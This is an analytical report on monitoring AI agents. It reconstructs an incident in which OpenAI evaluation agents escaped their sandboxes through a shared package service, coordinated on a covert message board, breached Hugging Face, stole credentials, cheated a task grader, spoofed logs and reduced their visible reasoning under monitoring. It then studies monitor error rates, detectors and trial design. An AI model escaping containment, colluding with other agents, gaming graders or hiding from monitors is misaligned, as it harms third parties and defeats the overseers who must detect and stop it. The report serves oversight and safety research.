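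The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They could still reach a shared service for installing software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

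### Three warnings before the breach

On 12 May, an agent in a training run posted the first message on the board, asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used the package service to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents kept using the board through June.

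On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop, and OpenAI let the agents continue. OpenAI's staff had read and investigated the warning, whereas Knight Capital's staff had generally not read theirs.

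One possible reason for that decision is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack things, so an alarm about scanning can easily look false. The responders also seem to have missed a more serious breach a day earlier, when agents gained administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

The next warning came late on 4 July, when the service stopped working under the volume of the agents' activity. Responders investigated on 5 July, found the administrator access, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials.

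The table compares these warnings with the alert that finally ended the runs. It counts from 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. (All times are in UTC.)

| Date | What OpenAI observed | Who observed it | What they did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Use of the message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No stop reported | About 46 days before the breach |
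| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | A security tool, then on-call responders | Let the run continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | A failed package service with unauthorised administrators | Monitoring systems, then security responders | Shut down and rebuilt the service | 5 days before |
| 19 July | Unusual use of access rights linked to the service | A security tool, then incident responders | Stopped the runs | 8 days after it began |

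OpenAI describes no stop condition for any of these signals, so each time a person had to decide whether to act. The responders on 19 July had the authority to stop the runs, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the team in May did, or whether the on-call staff in June could do more than advise. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff weren't always sure.

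A simple stop condition would have been "If an agent without internet permission reaches an outside address, pause its run." Nobody would have to judge how dangerous the agent is to apply it. The monitor would need a record of each run's permissions, because OpenAI allowed some training runs to use the internet.

### A restart within two days

OpenAI rebuilt the package service by 01:16 on 6 July, which also wiped the message board. The security team had removed the credential that all the agents shared and blocked the route they had used to gain administrator rights. It also reported the weakness to the service's developer. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed.

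The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again, and by 16:01 they had started a new message board.

The repair had fixed the service, but wiping the board could not remove what the research model had already learned. The model had trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet access existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

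On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for the July response either didn't know about it or didn't recognise its importance. If they had known, they might have asked whether the agents would build another. They could also have restarted a few runs first and watched for outside connections, though a small group might have taken longer to find a way out.

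### Eight days without an alarm

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying the attacker. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI's security tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July, eight days and seven hours after the breach began. The alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

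On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the agents because of a different attack and learned about the Hugging Face breach from the investigation, so its monitoring never detected the breach itself.

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

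### What 1,200 agents did together

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, unless otherwise noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to a summary of the findings in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that these figures cover only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as the incident. They leave out the first board, which agents had used since May.

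The investigators also found that, within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and much of the attack was an attempt to learn how that program worked. This effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how agents had found an answer, though many agents thought it would (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

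Some agents wrote plainly in their reasoning that something was wrong. One that declined to join in wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking." A monitor that read only this agent's reasoning could have raised an alarm.

The scale was visible only across many agents' transcripts. A single transcript might contain a few notes left on a shared service, which could be mistaken for one agent's odd behavior. Together, the agents left seventy thousand messages in seven days, about seven a minute, on a service they were supposed to use for installing software. A monitor that counted how many agents wrote to the service each hour would have detected a large group at work, even without reading the messages.

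Comparing tasks would also have suggested a cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of these tasks may be impossible, and agents that rarely gave up turned to increasingly risky methods. OpenAI could have removed the suspect tasks or given agents a way to report that they were stuck.

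Transcripts alone would have been unreliable evidence because, according to noze, 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI found that agents had tried to alter or erase their records, but it reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. Network records, which the agents don't write, would have been a useful check for both spoofed transcripts and altered records.

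### OpenAI's tests with hindsight

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the incident. The evidence is different for each safeguard.

OpenAI had turned off its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity because ExploitGym requires agents to develop attacks, which the classifiers would have flagged as unsafe. They would presumably have flagged agents that followed the rules too, so responders could not have used them to identify which agents had left the sandbox.

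In a new test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This result is promising for prevention, but the test doesn't measure whether a monitor can detect an attack that still happens.

OpenAI also applied its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, to a set of transcripts from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not report the number of transcripts or the false positive rate.

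The monitors that read agents' reasoning are the most relevant safeguard. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. In August, OpenAI claimed that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

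OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, and nobody has published an independent validation, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding these kinds of behaviour for its review of past runs. If the monitor in the replay had the same improvements, its success is weak evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. A replay of one incident also can't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

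The 30-hour figure depends on which escape OpenAI counts from. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website more than 76 hours before the breach, so the replay probably starts from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. OpenAI believes the alert would have let responders intervene well before the models could access external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But at 08:30 on 9 July, agents had already run code in an application that a customer was hosting with Modal, another cloud company. If the replay starts that night, the alert would have been too late for that customer.

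A recorded agent also can't react to the monitor by writing less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did.

The replay's biggest limitation is that it ends with an alert, so it can't test whether somebody would have decided to stop the agents. OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. Responders would have had enough time to act, because even the five and a half hours they took on 19 July would have fitted easily into 30 hours.

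### Changes to monitoring and response

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models as capable as Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use inside the company.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe four layers of monitoring. Small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

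The first layer also passes on a random 5% of the activity it classifies as harmless. If the classifiers had missed the entire July attack and each of the 700 agents had produced just one suspicious item, the sample would still have contained about 35 of those items. If only one agent had produced one such item, the sample would have had a 95% chance of missing it. Random checks are therefore much better at finding a collective pattern than a single bad action. Training runs for the most advanced models go straight to the second layer.

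The most important change may be a new rule that responders must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

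To address the gaps between teams, OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must respond. It is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which should help with cases like the version of the model that stayed in use until 29 July.

### Two other cases

OpenAI responded much faster in September, when a model reached the internet during a training run in an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune.

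Eighteen minutes is a big improvement on the 54 days between the first observations in May and the stop in July, but it is the time until somebody looked at the alert, not until the agent stopped. The sandbox had also failed again, so OpenAI still depended on a monitor to detect an escape after it happened.

In the other case, OpenAI reportedly learned only in August that in June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. A rule that gives responders 30 minutes to decide doesn't help if they don't receive an alert.

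### Did detection fail, or response?

Journalists who covered the technical report emphasised OpenAI's response to the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) likewise pointed to the escapes that OpenAI had observed in late May. OpenAI itself wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in an article published the same day that they "should have".

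The record indicates that OpenAI knew enough to stop the run between May and 5 July. People observed the message board, the internet access and the scanning, and the responders in June knew which evaluation was responsible. Detection was incomplete, since nobody noticed the administrator access for nine days.

Detection also failed after the restart on 7 July. Agents reached the internet, built a new board and spent three days inside another company's systems without triggering an alert that anyone acted on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The monitors most likely to detect the activity weren't running on these evaluations.

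The failure to respond was probably more important than the failure to detect, because it came first. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluations in June and investigated the message board, there might have been no breach to detect in July. Better monitoring alone would have sent another alert to people who had already decided such activity was acceptable. Detection was still partly to blame, since the on-call staff might have realized from a count of the agents involved that this was more than a hacking test going as planned.

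How OpenAI classified the problem also mattered. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". The July repair is consistent with that view. Security teams normally close a weakness and restart the service, which works if the attacker is outside. Here the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the restart gave them another chance.

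The new 30-minute rule would have required a pause on 27 June only if someone had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI cites violating a critical security boundary as an example, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have qualified. The rule therefore depends on the list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which OpenAI was still developing when it published its plan in August.

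## How reliable monitoring has proved

A company needs error rates from many cases to judge how reliable a monitor is. It also needs to know how common harm is in ordinary work, because most tests contain far more of it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the million actions that the invented company's fleet carries out each day are harmful. If its monitor had the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode, 0.4% false positives and 17% misses, a day would look like this:

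```
false alarms:  999,990 × 0.004 = about 4,000
real alarms:        10 × 0.83  = about 8
share real:     8 / 4,008      = about 1 in 500
```

A harmful action is about 200 times as likely to trigger this monitor as an acceptable one. But acceptable actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so only about 1 alarm in 500 is real. Catching every harmful action would raise that only to about 1 in 400. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 120,000 acceptable actions.

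If a clerk needs a minute to check each alarm, 4,000 alarms take 67 hours. The company would need more than eight clerks to find eight harmful actions.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Dubey, whose statistical monitor detects drift, also tested a language model as a second check. The model caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases, much worse than the 90% and 2% Dubey had assumed in earlier calculations. At the invented company, a model with the measured rates would reduce the 4,000 false alarms to about 208, but it would also dismiss nearly half of the real alarms.

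Even that estimate may be optimistic, because acceptable actions that the monitor wrongly flagged may be unusual enough that the judge gets them wrong too. The judge and the monitor also missed different kinds of cases. The judge caught every sudden change of goal. The monitor caught every case with corrupted context, but the judge caught only 18% of them, so a judge with the power to overrule the monitor would discard most of those detections.

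Another option is to group alarms by task. Suppose each task takes 50 actions, so the fleet completes 20,000 tasks a day, and the monitor alerts a person only after flagging three actions in the same task. The table assumes that the monitor's errors are independent.

| When a person gets an alert | False alerts a day | Harm found | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any flagged action | 4,000 | 8 of 10 actions | 1 in 500 |
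| After a flagged action that the judge also flags | 208 | 4 or 5 of 10 actions | 1 in 47 |
| After three flagged actions in a task, if two tasks contain all the harm | 22 | Usually both tasks | 1 in 12 |
| After three flagged actions in a task, if ten tasks contain one harmful action each | 22 | Almost none | Fewer than 1 in 100 |

Grouping works well when an agent keeps doing something harmful, such as reordering toner, but very badly when the harm is a single fraudulent payment. In practice it would leave more than 22 false alerts, because an agent with an unusual but legitimate task may trigger several alarms in a row. The monitor can still refuse each flagged action immediately and use the count only to decide when to involve a person.

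### What a small test can show

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true miss rates that fit this result, runs from about 9% to 30%. With 10 harmful actions a day, the hypothetical company would miss between about 330 and 1,100 a year.

A monitor that catches every harmful case in a test may still miss others. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have a 5% chance of catching all of 300 harmful cases (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 cases therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%, and supporting one below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no misses.

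The cases also have to be independent. If the company writes 10 attacks and rewords each one 30 times, a monitor that detects an attack in one wording will probably detect it in the others. The resulting 300 cases could provide little more evidence than 10 would, and no misses in 10 cases is evidence only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

A test comparing two monitors needs about 370 harmful cases for each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 17% miss rate from a 10% one. With 52 cases each, the worse monitor could easily score better.

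These calculations apply only to the kinds of failure included in the test. If all 300 cases involve duplicate orders and wrong prices, a perfect score is no evidence that the monitor would notice a leaked bid. More cases of the same kinds would narrow the confidence interval but still wouldn't test whether the monitor notices leaked bids.

### AgentForesight: finding the decisive error

Some detectors judge whether a task is going wrong, rather than whether one action is allowed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to do this for groups of agents working together. After each step, the model reads the record of the task so far and either lets the task continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. It is meant to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the task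 succeed.

The researchers collected 2,272 runs of coding, maths and web research tasks, and about half of the runs failed. In roughly two-thirds of the failures, they had planted the error, so they knew where it was. For the rest, they had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, propose a decisive step five times and check each proposal three times. They kept a proposal only if at least two checks confirmed it. Because the same model made and checked the proposals, it could confirm its own mistakes. The procedure also doesn't include correcting the step and rerunning the task, which would directly test whether the step was decisive.

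The model was first trained on pairs of partial trajectories, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. It was then rewarded for correct verdicts, with more credit for naming the right agent and a step close to the right one.

In a test on 332 runs held back from training, the specialised model named the exact step in 97 of 163 failed runs (59.5%) and raised a false alarm in 4 of 169 successful ones (2.4%). The published scores imply that it raised an alarm, whether or not at the right step, in 129 of the failures (79%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model and the best of the general-purpose ones compared, named the right step almost as often (54.0% of failures) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs.

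The false alarm rate is uncertain, though. Four false alarms in 169 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. More importantly, the researchers had removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that a language model judged to be off course. Ordinary successful work includes many such missteps. One of the four false alarms occurred when an agent wrongly rejected a correct answer and then corrected itself, as agents often do in practice.

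The scores also don't show how early the alarms came. They depend on which step the model names, so an alarm at step 9 that correctly blames step 4 counts as exact, even though the agents have carried out five more steps by then.

Each check took about one second on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 26 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's online service. The invented company would need about 12 processors to check a million actions a day one at a time, though checking several at once could reduce that number. It would pay about $3,000 a day to use DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their detector's verdicts to shut agents down automatically. They recommend showing operators the detector's confidence level and matching the response to it.

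### PrefixGuard: predicting failure from final results

Marking the faulty step in thousands of runs is slow and open to dispute. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only whether each run succeeded or failed, as recorded by four public benchmarks. The benchmarks supplied about 62,000 runs in total, covering web browsing, customer service, command-line work and a mixture of specialised tasks.

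The detector records the action, tool, arguments and result of each step. A small neural network then updates a running summary of the task and estimates the risk of failure. The researchers trained separate versions to predict failure over different periods, for example within the next three steps or at any point before the run ends. They used successful runs to set each version's alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms in no more than 10% of them.

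The last column below gives the average share of a failed run that remained when the detector raised the alarm. Failed runs that the detector missed count as zero.

| Benchmark | Predicts failure | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Share of run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (browsing) | Within 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| | At any time | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Within 3 steps | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
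| | At any time | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (specialised tasks) | Within 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| | At any time | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | Within 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| | At any time | 88% | 11% | 62% |

Predicting whether a task will fail at any point gives much earlier warnings but catches fewer failures on three of the four benchmarks. An early warning is valuable only if somebody can act on it, and knowing that a task will probably fail isn't enough to decide which of the next 20 actions to block.

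The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how often agents fail. On TerminalBench, 68% of runs fail, so about 94% of the long-range alarms would be real. At the invented company, perhaps 2% of the 20,000 daily tasks fail. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about 2,500 alarms a day, and only 1 in 7 would be real.

Some of the detector's early warnings may come from recognising difficult tasks rather than detecting mistakes. Every task in the test also appeared in the training data, in runs by the same or other agents. If most agents fail a task, the detector could learn to raise an alarm as soon as it recognises that task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unfamiliar tasks and agents.

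The detector doesn't call a language model while it runs, so it should need much less compute than AgentForesight. Training took two to five minutes on three of the benchmarks and between 45 minutes and about two hours on TerminalBench.

### How the detectors compare

Dubey's statistical monitor needs even less labelling because it learns only from healthy runs. Dubey also tested it on AgentForesight's public data, where its detection rate was 4.8%.

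| | AgentForesight | PrefixGuard | Dubey's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Runs with the decisive step marked | Runs marked as success or failure | Healthy runs only |
| Test data | 332 runs | About 6,200 runs | 1,882 runs from AgentForesight's data |
| Failures caught | 79%, or 60% with the right step | 51 to 99.7% | 4.8% |
| False alarms | 2.4% of successful runs | 7 to 13% of successful runs | Threshold set for 5% |
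| Earliness | Not reported | 4 to 62% of the run left | No detections if the run ended within 3 steps of the error |
| Cost | One second per step on a graphics processor | No language model calls | 0.2 milliseconds per step |
| Who ran the test | Its developers | Its developers | Its developer, on other researchers' data |

The detectors in the table can't be ranked because their tests used different tasks and definitions of failure. But the results suggest that labeling errors for training is worth the effort. AgentForesight and Dubey's monitor used the same collection of runs, and the detector trained on labels caught far more errors.

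On ATBench, another outside benchmark, Dubey's monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. It caught about half of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it needed, but under 4% of those in which an agent gave inaccurate information. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide for a company mainly worried about inaccurate information.

All the results in the table come from recorded runs, so none of these alarms stopped an agent. Independent measurements from ordinary use would be the most informative, but they are still scarce. Wang and colleagues tested another monitor, ProbGuard, in simulators. Anthropic tested auto mode on its employees' real work, but it also developed auto mode. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode independently, but they used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

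### Why accuracy falls in use

Changes to the agents or their work can make a monitor less accurate, as happened when Dubey's monitor was used on a different model. There has been little research on this problem. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. They classified 105 as mainly about how agents behave and only 14 as mainly about whether evidence stays valid as agents and their surroundings change. One person screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the papers' quality.

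Longer tasks give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. AgentForesight was tested on runs drawn from a collection in which the average run had 11.5 steps. If its false alarm rate per step stayed the same, a successful run of 100 steps would have about a 19% chance of triggering a false alarm, compared with 2.4% in the test. Its developers trained it on inputs of at most 8,192 tokens, which a long run could easily exceed.

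However, some detectors do better on longer runs. On AgentForesight's data, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of failures in runs that continued for at least nine steps after the error. Only 7% of the failures came from such runs.

People may disagree about which step contains the decisive error. In one test run, agents had to say whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The managing agent answered "Yes" at step 1 without looking anything up, repeated it at step 2, and then submitted it. The answer key gives step 2 as the decisive error, so AgentForesight was marked wrong for choosing step 1, though many people would agree with its choice. Of the 28 misplaced alarms that Zhang and colleagues examined, 21 were off by a single step.

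Disagreement about what counts as success matters more. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules based on a shop's policies and checked customer service runs against them. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. In some, an agent acted on an order whose status no longer allowed that action. A detector trained on final results would learn to treat these runs as good work.

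Labels are harder to obtain after deployment. Reliable labels from real use often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It collects experts' views and doesn't measure how much accuracy falls.

Missing labels would also bias the feedback that managers at the invented company get. An office manager whose order the monitor wrongly blocks will complain the same day, but nobody will complain about a fraudulent payment it allowed until someone discovers the fraud. A company that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too lenient.

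Agents can also change in response to a monitor. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that AI systems may behave differently when they detect monitoring, and GPT-6 Astra wrote less of its reasoning when researchers mentioned a monitor. Agents can change even without recognising the monitor. If developers reward agents for completing tasks without interruption, training will favour actions the monitor doesn't flag, including harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar effect and recommend updating the detector as agents change.

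Finally, Anthropic's study of permission requests showed that reviewers become less careful as requests pile up. Rare harm makes this worse, because if only 1 alarm in 500 is real, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 99.8% of the time and may go weeks without learning of a mistake. If reviewers dismissed half of the real alarms, the monitor would still flag 8 of the invented company's 10 daily harmful actions, but the company would stop only about 4.

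### How to test a complete monitor

A sound trial has to follow each problem from its first harmful action until everything connected with it has stopped. The invented company could do this by planting ten faults a day for 30 days. This would double the number of problems, but real alarms would still be rare, at about 1 in 240, so reviewers would work under nearly normal conditions. Reviewers should know that trials take place but not which alarms are part of one.

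The company would run the faults in a copy of the purchasing system, with test suppliers and a test bank, so it could let them continue without losing money. Reviewers would receive the resulting alarms in the same queue as real ones. The company would also need to decide in advance what counts as harm and which results would be good enough, because otherwise it might be tempted to call a missed fault harmless afterwards.

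An outside team should choose some of the fault types and keep them secret from the people who tune the monitor. Suppose 180 faults belong to six familiar types, such as duplicate orders and misplaced decimals, and 120 belong to four secret types. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Familiar types | Secret types |
|---|---|---|
| Faults planted | 180 | 120 |
| Monitor raised an alarm | 162 (90%) | 72 (60%) |
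| Somebody or something ordered a stop | 150 (83%) | 60 (50%) |
| All related activity stopped | 144 (80%) | 54 (45%) |
| Median detection delay | 3 actions | 40 actions |
| Average loss before the stop | €900 | €4,000 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this monitor as catching 90% of faults, but it led to a complete stop in only 45% of the unfamiliar ones. The drop at each stage also shows where to spend money. Better detection would help most with unfamiliar faults. The monitor missed 18 familiar faults, and another 18 continued despite an alarm, so detection and response need equal attention there.

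The company should include missed faults when it reports detection delay. If a monitor catches half of the faults after two actions and misses the rest, averaging only the detected faults gives a misleading delay of two actions. Treating the delay for each missed fault as longer than any measured delay avoids this, and the median can still be calculated as long as the monitor catches more than half of the faults.

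Losses can grow between the alarm and the stop. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm at the fifth €300 toner order, but the agent has already passed two more to a payment agent. The loss is then €2,100, up from €1,500 at the alarm. The company can measure how much the monitor saved by running the same fault without it. If the agent then places all 40 orders and loses €12,000, the monitor prevented a loss of €9,900.

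The trial also has to test the stops. After each stop, somebody should check whether any agent acted again, whether scheduled orders still went out and whether a restart caused duplicate payments. The results should separate automatic stops from those ordered by a person, because that person may be asleep when a stop is needed.

Agents may respond differently to the same fault on different days, and Mirto and colleagues recommend measuring this variation. The company could run each fault several times, but it should count the repeats as one case when calculating confidence intervals. With 30 independent faults of one type and no misses, it could claim a miss rate below about 10% for that type. It should also let a few skilled testers study the monitor and try to get past it. Their results should be reported separately, because a deliberate attacker's success rate is a poor measure of how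 well the monitor catches accidental failures.

Needless stops are best measured on real work, over a period that includes a month-end and preferably the stocktake. Some cost only a clerk's time, while others hold up packaging that the company needs for a shipment. A count would give both the same weight, so the company should record the cost of each stop:

```
monthly benefit = loss prevented per fault × real faults per month
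                  − cost of needless stops
                  − cost of running the monitor
```

If needless stops and running costs come to €15,000 a month, a monitor that saves €9,900 per fault must prevent at least two faults a month to pay for itself. The company has to use its own records to estimate how often real faults occur, because it planted the trial's 300 faults itself. For rare and ruinous losses, that estimate will be too uncertain to show whether the monitor is worth its cost, and the company may reasonably keep one that loses money in most months.
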